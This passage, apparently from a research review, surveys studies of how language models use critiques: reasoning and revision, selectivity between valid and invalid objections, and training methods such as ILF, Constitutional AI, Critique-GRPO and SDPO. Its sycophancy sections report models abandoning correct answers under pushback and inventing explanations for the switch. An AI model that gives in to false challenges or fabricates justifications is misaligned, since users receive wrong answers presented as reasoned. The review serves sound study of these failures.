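Some direct comparisons favour reasoning. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave models the results of running their programs and let them revise up to ten times. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often stopped after one or two rounds. R1 and V3 are a fairly well-matched pair because they come from the same base model. But a model given test results still has to work out what went wrong, and reasoning should help with that even if it doesn't help a model follow advice. When given written checklists in RefineBench, the reasoning versions of the Qwen3 and Llama models did worse than the ordinary versions, though the token limit may explain the Qwen3 result.

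Testing a single model with reasoning on and off gives a closer comparison. *CCTU* (2026) did this on tasks that require calling software tools under strict rules. Most models did better with reasoning on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one case, after a query failed, Opus without reasoning adjusted it and found the information. With reasoning, it changed several settings at once on every attempt and never found the right combination. Another model, Seed-2.0-Pro, received feedback that it must call certain tools in parallel but did not account for it in its reasoning. In the Feedback Friction tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left problems unsolved both with and without extended thinking.

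These comparisons use the same reasoning-trained model in both settings, so they measure the effect of writing a chain of thought rather than the effect of reasoning training.

Reasoning models can also use a long chain of thought to develop a wrong idea. In *Query Your Way Out* (2026), models had to identify a hidden concept by asking questions over several turns. GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 reasoning model often settled on a few specific candidates at the start and had trouble recovering when these were wrong. For example, after a wrong guess in a puzzle about a rare immune disorder, R1 went on listing particular diseases instead of asking a question that could rule out many at once.

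*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) similarly found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash could acknowledge a correction without acting on it, mostly in programming, where they kept code built on the old assumption. Across all tasks, the mismatch was small, and Flash revised slightly more often than it acknowledged corrections.

Newer models handle at least simple changes well in programming. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, the only change to the programming tasks was a new name for a function. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 93% of these tasks with or without the change, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 88% in both cases. Across four kinds of task, eight models averaged 55.4% when the requirements stayed the same, 49.9% when the user changed one, and 47.4% when the user suggested a change and then rejected it. Models may therefore sometimes act on a comment merely because it is in the conversation.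 The study doesn't separate the effect of reasoning training from other differences between the models.

This evidence doesn't establish that reasoning training generally makes models worse at using critiques. The experiments that hold the starting model fixed do find losses, but in the variety of answers and in how well models follow formatting requests. The evidence that reasoning helps comes mostly from tasks where the model has to find the fault itself.

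### Training on conversations with critiques

Klissarov and colleagues changed training to reward critique use directly. A model attempts a problem, and if it fails, a teacher comments on the attempt and the model tries again. The teacher can be the same model with access to the solution. The reward is 1 if the model gets the right answer before the turns run out and 0 otherwise.

The reward is still a single bit, but the model can now receive it after reading a critique. If the model fails, reads that it used the wrong boundary condition and then succeeds, the training step reinforces the revision as well as the first attempt. The step therefore samples from $\pi(x_1 \mid t, x_0, f)$, the model's distribution over revisions $x_1$ given the task $t$, its first attempt $x_0$ and the critique $f$, which ordinary reasoning training leaves out.

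Gemini 2.5 Flash already had ordinary reasoning training. Klissarov and colleagues trained one copy further on single attempts and another on conversations, both with mathematics problems, and then tested them with a teacher on other subjects. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

| | No further training | Single attempts | Conversations with critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
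| Programming (Codeforces) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Giving Flash more training on single attempts made practically no difference, while training it on conversations helped on all three tasks. Two thirds of the average gain came from the language puzzles, so the benefit on the other two tasks was modest. The negligible effect of more single-attempt training doesn't show that such training never helps models use critiques, because Flash had already had so much of it.

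The experiment with Gemma 3 12B is cleaner because Gemma was not a reasoning model. Again, only training on conversations increased what the model gained from later critiques. When the researchers tested the two trained versions on programming problems instead of mathematics, single-attempt training had barely helped, while the conversation-trained version again improved in later turns. In this case, reasoning training did not teach the model to use critiques, but it did not clearly damage its ability to use them either.

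On hard mathematics problems, the conversation-trained Flash almost caught up with Gemini 2.5 Pro after several rounds of critiques. Google doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but Klissarov and colleagues describe Pro as ten times as big as Flash. Training can therefore account for a good part of the difference between a small and a large model. Pro did not get the same training, though, and might have moved ahead again if it had.

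The trained model may also have learned something broader than reading critiques. On ten tasks without a teacher, such as Wordle and solving a maze, it beat the original Flash by nearly 5 points on average, although it got worse at editing code. These tasks contain no critiques, so some of the gain must come from trying something new more readily after a failure. Klissarov and colleagues don't report a run with critiques written for other problems, which would have shown how much of the improvement depended on the advice itself.

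Rewarding this readiness is risky because the teacher comments only when the answer is wrong, so during training the model never sees a critique it should reject. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether the method could encourage sycophancy, where a model gives in to users even when they are mistaken. Training without any critiques can also make a model more sycophantic. Over three stages of such training on chemistry problems, the drop in Qwen3-8B's accuracy when it was told it was wrong, whether or not it was, grew from 3.7 to 9.2 points.

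## Telling valid critiques from invalid ones

Users sometimes object to correct answers, so a model that follows every critique will make some correct answers worse. A high rate of following critiques can therefore be a fault.

### Selectivity

A critique is valid if it is right about the output and invalid if it is not. If a model accepts a share $a$ of valid critiques and a share $b$ of invalid ones, its *selectivity* is $a - b$. A model that accepts all critiques or rejects all of them has a selectivity of zero.

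Suppose model A accepts 95% of valid critiques and 60% of invalid ones, while model B accepts 80% and 10%. A's selectivity is 35 points and B's is 70. Suppose also that accepting a valid critique always fixes a wrong answer, and accepting an invalid one always spoils a right answer. If a share $v$ of the critiques is valid, the average gain per critique is

$$G = av - b(1-v).$$

Model A does better than model B when

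$$0.95v - 0.60(1-v) > 0.80v - 0.10(1-v),$$

which simplifies to $0.15v > 0.50(1-v)$, or $v > 0.50/0.65 \approx 0.77$. So A is the better model only when more than about 77% of critiques are valid. For 100 critiques, the answers fixed minus the answers spoiled are:

| Valid critiques | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | +79.5 | +71 |
| 77 | +59 | +59 |
| 50 | +17.5 | +35 |
| 20 | −29 | +8 |

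If spoiling a right answer does twice as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good, the break-even point rises to 87%.

The last row is more plausible than it looks. If a critic objects to every answer, the share of valid objections equals the model's error rate. A model that is right 80% of the time would then face four invalid objections for every valid one. Its accuracy would end up at 51% if it responded to objections as A does, and at 88% if it responded as B does.

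RefineBench and Feedback Friction tested only responses to valid critiques, so their scores can't show selectivity.

### Agreement with users

Early work on this problem mostly studied sycophancy about opinions. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated view. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2023) found the same trend in Google's PaLM models, and found that instruction tuning strengthened it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five commercial assistants. It also found that people often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them, so training on human preferences plausibly contributes to sycophancy.

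Training can make a model more likely to agree with a user's political opinions but less likely to give up a correct answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. Instruction tuning raised the rate at which they agreed with the user's opinion from about 72% for all three to 80–92%, but lowered the rate at which rebuttals turned right answers into wrong ones from 59–78% to 51–61%. The figures from before tuning are less certain because the base models often wrote incoherent replies, which the researchers had to filter out.

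Later training on human preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Two of the models then went through reinforcement learning on checkable problems. During that stage, OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose from 82% to 94% and its rate of spoiled answers from 64% to 68%, while the other model barely changed.

The size trend has also reversed in some newer tests. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models within a family were less sycophantic, as were reasoning models. The largest reductions were 81.4% for larger models and 21.6% for reasoning models.

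### Challenges without reasons

A user who only asks "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information about the problem, so the model should check its answer and keep it if it finds no error.

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, put five such challenges to ten models on seven classification tasks. Some only expressed doubt, while others added that the user had a PhD or that a teacher had called the answer wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Here are six of the models, with the percentages of right and wrong first answers that they changed:

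| | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.5 | 77.7 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 58.8 | 63.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.9 | 79.7 | 24.8 |
| Claude 2 | 53.4 | 69.7 | 16.3 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 9.7 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 | 10.4 | 30.3 | 19.9 |

The difference is a rough measure of selectivity, since a model can change one wrong answer to another. Bison was the steadiest of the six but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The larger Llama was steadier than the smaller one but no more selective.

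All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but all lost accuracy. The proportion of challenges that were valid explains much of this loss. GPT-4 started with about 88% of its answers right, so changing a tenth of those lowered its accuracy by about 9 points, while changing 30% of its wrong answers could raise it by at most 3.5.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) measured how often pushback turned right answers wrong and wrong answers right in five Qwen and three Llama models. The smallest Qwen, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave up 31% of its right answers, 3.9 times the rate at which it repaired wrong ones (about 8%), for a selectivity of −23 points. The two rates were about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the repair rate was higher at 14 billion. This contradicted the researchers' prediction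 that pushback would do more harm than good at every size.

The repair rates come from only 120 to 224 cases per model, and they depend on base capability, because a model given a bare challenge must find the right answer itself. The same problem affects the chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, which abandons right answers and rarely repairs wrong ones, giving it a selectivity of −16 to −26 points.

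The length of the reply also matters. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) challenged models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that resisting pressure conflicted with accepting correction mostly when replies were too short for the model to finish its reasoning. With longer replies, models corrected more answers than they spoiled in most settings. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference.

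Size helped less in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024). After the challenge "I don't think so. Are you sure?", Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 61.6% to 34.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. Each model lost about 45% of its starting accuracy.

### False challenges to reasoning models

A model that has worked out an answer step by step might be expected to defend it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, tested this with questions about images, charts and diagrams. Whenever a model answered correctly, they told it that it was wrong, for example with "No, that's incorrect. Please verify your answer." Average accuracy over three benchmarks changed as follows (in %):

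| | Before | After | Share of right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 73.2 | 47.6 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8 | 41.1 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.3 | 40.5 | 42 |

In one problem, all three models correctly read a circle's radius as 5, then switched to 4 after the denial and made up an explanation. Zhu and colleagues also built a harder benchmark on which accuracy fell by more than 53 points, but they chose its questions partly because these same models had backed down on them.

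The experiment shows that reasoning doesn't prevent this failure. It can't show that reasoning training causes it, because the researchers didn't test models without that training for comparison. They also didn't challenge wrong answers, so the results can't show whether a model changed its answer after every denial or was selective but somewhat too compliant.

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) compared nine reasoning models with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. They challenged the models' correct answers to multiple-choice questions eight times in a row, with messages ranging from "Are you sure?" to insults and false claims of expertise. Eight of the nine reasoning models were more consistent than GPT-4o, but they were also newer and started with higher accuracy, so reasoning training may not explain all of the difference.

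Among the reasoning models, GPT-OSS-120B gave a wrong answer at some point on 5% of the questions it had first got right, DeepSeek-R1 on 40%, and Claude 4.5 on 52%. Suggesting a particular wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model, while claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective.

Newer results with video show a similar spread across models. In *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026), false denials lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 5.9 points and Qwen3-VL's by 42.1, although the two models started with about the same accuracy.

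Giving a model the evidence doesn't always protect it from a false challenge either. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete evidence for the right answer and had a user insist on a wrong one. The user's message lowered accuracy by 32.9 points for Nemotron, 12.6 for gpt-oss and 3.5 for Qwen3.5. Of the 67 right answers that gpt-oss lost, it replaced only 19 with the user's answer, and in 34 cases it declined to answer. A false challenge can therefore lower accuracy even when the model doesn't accept the user's claim.

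### Challenges with arguments

Most real critiques give some reason, and a good reason should change a model's answer. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores resistance to pressure and response to evidence under separate rules. In its example, a team lead suspects a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. The model should maintain that nothing proves intent if the team lead only insists, but change its answer if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it.

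*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions. It challenged their answers with rebuttals of four strengths: a bare objection, one with a claim to expertise, one with a justification, and one with a citation. It counted every change of answer as sycophancy, and Pulipaka and colleagues criticize this because some of the changes were warranted. A wrong answer became right in 43.52% of responses, and a right answer became wrong in 14.66%.

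Those figures are shares of all responses, so selectivity can't be calculated from them without knowing how many of the first answers were wrong. If 60% had been wrong, the models would have accepted about 73% of valid rebuttals and 37% of invalid ones. If 75% had been wrong, they would have accepted about 58% of each, and selectivity would have been zero.

Fanous and colleagues found that bare objections led to the most changes to a correct answer, while rebuttals with citations led to the most changes to an incorrect one. Such results can also depend on small details of the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, found that where the prompt placed an instruction about the output format affected how often models gave way.

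*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when a user gave it as a reply than when the models judged both arguments side by side. So some models can evaluate an argument better than their behaviour in conversation suggests.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used prewritten conversations about trivia to test how models of different sizes respond to valid and invalid persuasion. In half of the conversations, the model's side had the right answer and the other side argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the roles were reversed. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 59% of the good corrections, and the 70B version accepted 62%. But when the model's side was right, the 8B model kept its answer only 27% of the time, compared with 55% for the 70B model. FB-Bench found the same pattern in the same two models, so larger size seems to help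 here mainly with rejecting bad critiques.

The larger Llama's advantage disappeared when an adversary argued for misinformation over several rounds. The larger model adopted the misinformation in 61% of cases, compared with 54% for the smaller one.

In *MyMentorLLM* (2026), models playing trainee psychotherapists diagnosed simulated patients, received written feedback from a mentor and then diagnosed the patients again. The feedback helped larger models, but Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest, abandoned 12 to 16% of its correct diagnoses and became less accurate overall. Qwen3.5-9B abandoned 4.8% of its correct diagnoses, and the other larger models abandoned almost none.

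Across model families, size is a poor predictor of how well a model tells valid critiques from invalid ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, gave 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters the unanimous answer of several supposed peers, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On MMLU, the models adopted 60% of right peer answers when they had been wrong and 23% of wrong peer answers when they had been right. The difference between these rates, a measure of selectivity, was about 37 points on MMLU but only about 15 on the harder science questions of GPQA.

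How often a model gave up right answers had practically no correlation with its number of active parameters (0.01 on MMLU), but more accurate models gave them up less often (a correlation of −0.64). *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), however, found that larger models were typically better both at keeping right answers and at correcting wrong ones. It compared sizes within the Qwen and Llama families, where training differs less.

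Adding a reason to the peers' wrong answer had little effect. The models adopted the answer 22.8% of the time when the peers only stated it and 24.9% when they gave a one-line rationale. The rate fell to 18.6% when the peers claimed to be certain.

### Asking models to be more careful

Hussain and Nielbo also tried five prompts meant to stop models from giving in. All five lowered selectivity on both MMLU and GPQA, because they mostly made models less likely to change their answers. On MMLU, asking the model to reflect on its answer raised the share of right answers kept by 7.9 points but lowered the share of right corrections accepted by 15.3. Asking it to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name raised the first share by 4.9 points and lowered the second by 10.7.

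When the model reasoned through the question first, it kept its right answers 7.2 points more often and accepted right corrections 9.6 points more often on subjects where it could derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics. Neither figure changed much on subjects that depend on recall.

Hussain and Nielbo take this to mean that a model needs an independent way to check a claim. That is plausible, but the models gave their original answers without reasoning, and the study didn't test them reasoning without seeing peer answers. Some of the "accepted" corrections may be on problems that the model would have solved by reasoning alone.

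### Training for both

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to train models to accept good corrections and resist bad ones. They had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B debate trivia questions in assigned roles. A persuader might appeal to logic, emotion or authority, and a listener might be agreeable or stubborn. At each turn, the speaker wrote several alternative replies, so the debate branched into a tree.

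A reply $y$ scored a point if its answer was right, plus the scores of all the replies that followed directly from it:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y').$$

Here $c(y)$ is the set of those next replies, so a reply also scores higher if it leads the debate towards right answers. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternatives. *Persuasion-balanced training* used equal numbers of examples in which the model should accept persuasion and examples in which it should resist it. For comparison, they trained other copies on only one kind of example.

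The table gives two percentages for each model: right answers kept under bad persuasion, then right answers adopted after good persuasion.

| | Untrained | Accept only | Resist only | Balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 25 / 66 | 21 / 63 | 65 / 22 | 53 / 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 / 59 | 28 / 57 | 55 / 19 | 62 / 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 / 62 | 42 / 66 | 51 / 14 | 80 / 69 |

Training models only to resist invalid critiques cut their acceptance of good corrections by 40 to 48 points. In the largest model, it also didn't improve resistance, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer.

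The evidence against training models only to accept corrections is weaker. This training lowered the largest model's resistance by 13 points, but results varied by about 10 points between runs, and the two smaller models' resistance changed little. The smaller models also accepted slightly fewer good corrections than before, so the training didn't reliably teach acceptance.

If every wrong reply to bad persuasion counts as acceptance, balanced training raised selectivity in all three models, including from 16 to 49 points in the largest and from −14 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B. With balanced training, the 8-billion-parameter model was more selective than the 70-billion-parameter model without it. The test conversations were generated by the same procedure as the training data, which makes these gains look somewhat better than they are. Still, some of the benefit carried over beyond these conversations.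 The largest model adopted misinformation in 23% of cases instead of 61%, and asking it "Are you sure?" no longer reduced its accuracy.

One test conversation was about who scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final apart from Geoff Hurst. The model's side had said that nobody did, and the other side correctly argued that Martin Peters did. The model trained only to resist replied that Peters's goal was an own goal by a German player. The balanced model accepted the correction.

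Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when the balanced 8-billion-parameter model would switch answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted about 96% of its choices. How confident the other side sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to choose whichever answer it found more plausible. This works well when it partly knows the right answer, but if it is confident in a false belief, it will reject a valid correction. Similarly, the solvers in Feedback Friction rarely benefited from hints when nearly all their samples agreed. The rule is also harder to apply to critiques of summaries or programs, because the model can't simply compare the probabilities of two short answers.

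## Training models on revisions made from critiques

Training methods such as ILF use critiques to improve a model's first answers, so that users don't have to point out the same fault every time. This is attractive for alignment because a person can often say what is wrong with an answer without being able to write a better one.

Even if small models can't use critiques, ILF might still work for them if another model writes the revisions, or if there is a reliable way to pick out the few good revisions they write themselves.

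### How ILF works

One round of ILF has five steps:

1. The model writes an initial output for each task.
2. A person writes a critique of it.
3. A *reviser*, a language model that sees the task, the initial output and the critique, writes several revisions.
4. A *selector* picks the best revision.
5. The developers fine-tune the original model to write that revision when it sees only the task.

In the example of the three lowest positive numbers, the model would learn to include the filter in its first program. The developers can then collect critiques of the new model's outputs and start another round.

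In theory, the model should learn a distribution that favours good outputs,

$$p^*(x_1 \mid t) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(x_1, t)\big),$$

where $R$ is the quality of output $x_1$ for task $t$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours quality. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so ILF samples from a substitute:

$$q(x_1 \mid t) = \sum_{x_0,\, f} \pi_\psi(x_1 \mid t, x_0, f)\; p(f \mid t, x_0)\; \pi_\theta(x_0 \mid t).$$

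From right to left, the factors are the model's initial output $x_0$, the person's critique $f$ and the reviser's revision. Strictly, each sample should then get the weight $p^*/q$, but $q$ is too hard to compute. Scheurer and colleagues treat it as constant and let $\beta$ go to infinity, so that only the revision with the highest rating, $x_1^*$, counts. The objective is then to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\log \pi_\theta(x_1^* \mid t)\big].$$

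The ability to use critiques affects training only through the reviser, $\pi_\psi$. A better reviser produces more revisions worth keeping, but the model trains only on those the selector keeps.

The reviser can also be a different model from the one being trained, $\pi_\theta$. In the summary experiment, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 wrote the initial summaries and the revisions, but the researchers trained the plain GPT-3 of the same size because OpenAI's service didn't allow customers to fine-tune the instruction-tuned model.

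### What selection can make up for

Before any fine-tuning, only 2% of CodeGen-Mono's revisions passed the tests. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\% \quad\text{in ten attempts,}\qquad 1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 45\% \quad\text{in thirty.}$$

In practice, ten attempts gave a correct revision for only 13.8% of tasks. The formula overestimates the success rate because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that a quarter of the tasks have an 8% chance per attempt and the rest have none. The average chance is still 2%, but ten attempts would succeed on 14% of tasks and thirty on only 23%.

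A model that revises poorly can still produce correct training data, though less of it and mostly from easier tasks. Chen and colleagues had 128 tasks for this step. At a 23% success rate, the original model might have supplied about 29 correct programs, which would still have been useful. The copy they fine-tuned on 44 examples supplied 78, one for each task it solved in 30 attempts.

This works for code because unit tests reject most bad revisions. Each exercise has only three tests, so a wrong program may occasionally pass.

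Selecting summaries is harder. Scheurer and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned GPT-3 whether each of five revisions was an improvement that incorporated the critique. They worded the question in five ways and averaged the probability of a "yes". The revision with the highest average beat a randomly chosen one 56% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points. A perfect selector would win 90% of the time, because the random choice would also be the best revision one time in five, which counts as half a win. The model was thus about 15% of the way from guessing (50%) to perfect selection.

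### Results for code and summaries

Chen and colleagues trained copies of CodeGen-Mono on different solutions to the same tasks, then tested them on 100 other tasks without critiques:

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions from the benchmark | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's revisions from its own critiques | 25% | 59% |
| Annotators' corrected programs | 33% | 68% |
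| 78 selected revisions (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

The difference between 36% and 33% could easily be chance on 100 tasks. But ILF clearly did better than training on the benchmark's reference solutions, which are also correct. The researchers suggest that the reference solutions were too unlike the programs CodeGen-Mono would normally write, since the model assigned very low probability to more of them. Revisions of the model's own programs are closer to its style and so probably easier to learn from. If that is right, a reviser that resembles the model being trained has an advantage that its success rate doesn't measure.

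The gains were smaller for summaries. Evaluators preferred GPT-3's summaries to human ones 31.3% of the time after it was trained on 5,000 selected revisions, 28.9% after it was trained on human summaries, and 27.3% after it was trained on the initial summaries, which involved no critiques. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 that had written the initial summaries scored 22.5%. More than half of ILF's 8.8-point advantage over that model therefore didn't depend on critiques, and the remaining 4 points could partly be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

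ILF also needed more data here than it did for code. With 100 critiques, the trained model did worse than the instruction-tuned GPT-3, whereas 78 revisions were enough to improve the code model. The weak selector may be one reason.

A better selector made a large difference. The researchers trained a *reward model* with 13 billion parameters on people's choices between pairs of summaries. They used it to choose among finished summaries, not among revisions for training. When it picked one of 64 summaries that the ILF-trained model wrote for each post, evaluators preferred the result to the human summary 50.8% of the time. When it picked from 64 summaries by the instruction-tuned GPT-3, without ILF, the result also beat every fine-tuned model that had no reward model. Selection therefore accounts for much of the rise to 50.8%, even though the reward model had less than a tenth as many parameters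 as the model that wrote the summaries.

### Constitutional AI as a training method

Bai and colleagues trained on revisions at a much larger scale by having the model write the critiques too. They used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and about three quarters of these prompts came from a model. For each prompt, the assistant answered, then critiqued and revised its answer four times, each time using one of 16 written principles picked at random.

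The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on more than 730,000 revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers. They did not select among the revisions, so the typical one had to be good enough to learn from, and for this task it apparently was. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, even though the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

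The resulting model was less harmful than an assistant trained by RLHF only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained by RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. In a second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model judged which one fitted a principle better. A preference model trained on these judgments and on human judgments of helpfulness supplied the reward. The final model was less harmful than all the others.

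Bai and colleagues describe the first stage mainly as a way to give reinforcement learning a better starting point. The second stage doesn't require the model to revise anything, so a model that revises poorly would presumably need a longer second stage but could still complete it. The second stage does need a capable judge, and larger models were better at identifying harmful answers.

### Learning from critiques during reinforcement learning

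A model trained with ILF learns nothing from revisions that fail. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat ILF as a special case of reinforcement learning in which a correct revision has a weight of 1 and a wrong one has a weight of 0. Their method subtracts the average score of the model's first answers from each weight. If a quarter of the first answers were right, a correct revision gets a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25, so training also makes the model less likely to give the wrong answer. They found that this worked better than ILF's rule.

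A model trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) alone learns nothing from a question when all of its answers are wrong. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds revisions to the training for such questions. The model gets a critique of each answer and revises the answer. It is then trained on the first answers and some of the revisions, with preference for correct revisions.

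The researchers tested whether critiques could help on such questions, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with GRPO. The model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. When it was told only that its answer was wrong, 2.1% of its revisions were correct. With a step-by-step critique, 36.5% were correct, although only 60% of the critiques were valid.

The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, with GPT-4o as the critic during training:

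| | Untrained | GRPO | Critique-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.5 | 24.8 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.2 | 63.8 | 68.3 |

Qwen3 32B gained 4.0 points over GRPO, slightly less than the 3-billion-parameter Llama. There is no sign here that small models benefit less.

Not all of these gains come from the critiques. For Qwen2.5 7B, 1.5 of the 5.9 points came from dropping a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and GRPO can also be run without that penalty. When the model was told only that its answer was incorrect, it still reached 44.6, so the content of the critiques added about 2.5 points.

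Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, remove the written revision altogether. Their method, SDPO, has the model reread its own attempt with the feedback in the prompt. If $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the attempt and $y_{<j}$ the text before it, the advantage of that token is

$$A_j = \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid t, f, y_{<j})}{\pi(y_j \mid t, y_{<j})}.$$

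In one example, the task is to return all numbers from 1 to $n$, and Qwen3-8B writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the feedback is added to the prompt, the model assigns the `+ 1` a much lower probability. If that probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the advantage for the `+ 1` would be −2.2, while the advantages for the other tokens would stay close to zero. Training then makes the model less likely to write the `+ 1` even without the feedback. GRPO would give every token of the program the same advantage.

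The formula compares the same model with and without feedback, which is close to the definition of critique use. If the model ignores the feedback, the advantage is zero everywhere and the model learns nothing. If it misreads the feedback, it learns the wrong behavior, and SDPO has no selector to prevent this. SDPO therefore depends more than ILF does on how well the model uses critiques.

On a set of 131 recent programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. Fine-tuning it on successful revisions, much as in ILF, gave 42.7%. Smaller Qwen3 models, down to 0.6 billion parameters, did only slightly better with SDPO than with GRPO, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did worse with SDPO. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to spot its own mistakes in this way emerges with scale. The results are equally consistent with gradual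 improvement, since even the smallest Qwen3 model benefited slightly from SDPO.

The feedback in these experiments consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus one of the model's own correct programs for the same problem if it had written one, so it was also not a written critique. In shorter runs, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 39.9% with the test output alone, 42.6% with its own correct program alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt lowered this to 44.5%, because the model then tended to stick to what it had written.

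In *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) directly tested how much this kind of training depends on a model's ability to use feedback. Before training, they measured how much better each model did with the feedback in its prompt than without it. Across Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, this difference predicted the gain from training almost perfectly. Each extra point of benefit from the feedback corresponded to about 1.5 extra points of gain from training. Four models are limited evidence, and the feedback again came with a correct solution, but the result suggests that small models gain little from this method because they benefit little from the feedback before training.

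Small models may learn more when the feedback is more helpful. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with critiques from a 32-billion-parameter model. The critic was given a reference solution, copied the small model's correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. Average accuracy reached 35.8%, compared with 30.6% when the feedback was just the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO.

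These figures overstate the advantage over GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and the researchers used those same problems to pick the best point in each training run. By the end of training, the lead over GRPO was only about 8 points. The model also reasoned at length when it reread its attempts with feedback, a step GRPO didn't include. Still, a model nearly the same size as the one that failed with SDPO learned a good deal from critiques that matched its own steps.

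### Does weak critique use rule these methods out?

The small models in these studies could often revise well enough, or learn to. A model can even learn from feedback before it can write a correct revision. Hübotter and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B feedback on nine very hard programming problems, and at first it never produced a correct program. After many small training updates on its own failures, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53% of the time, compared with 42% for independent attempts without training. Song and colleagues also trained models to predict the critique of their own answer, which requires no revision, and this too beat GRPO.

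With ILF and Critique-GRPO, a model can train on revisions written by another model. Revisions from a weaker model can even help a stronger one. When an untuned Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions for its instruction-tuned version, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 65.6, against 63.8 with GRPO. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) found that small models wrote poor training examples for themselves, so it used a larger model to write the examples and filtered out the bad ones.

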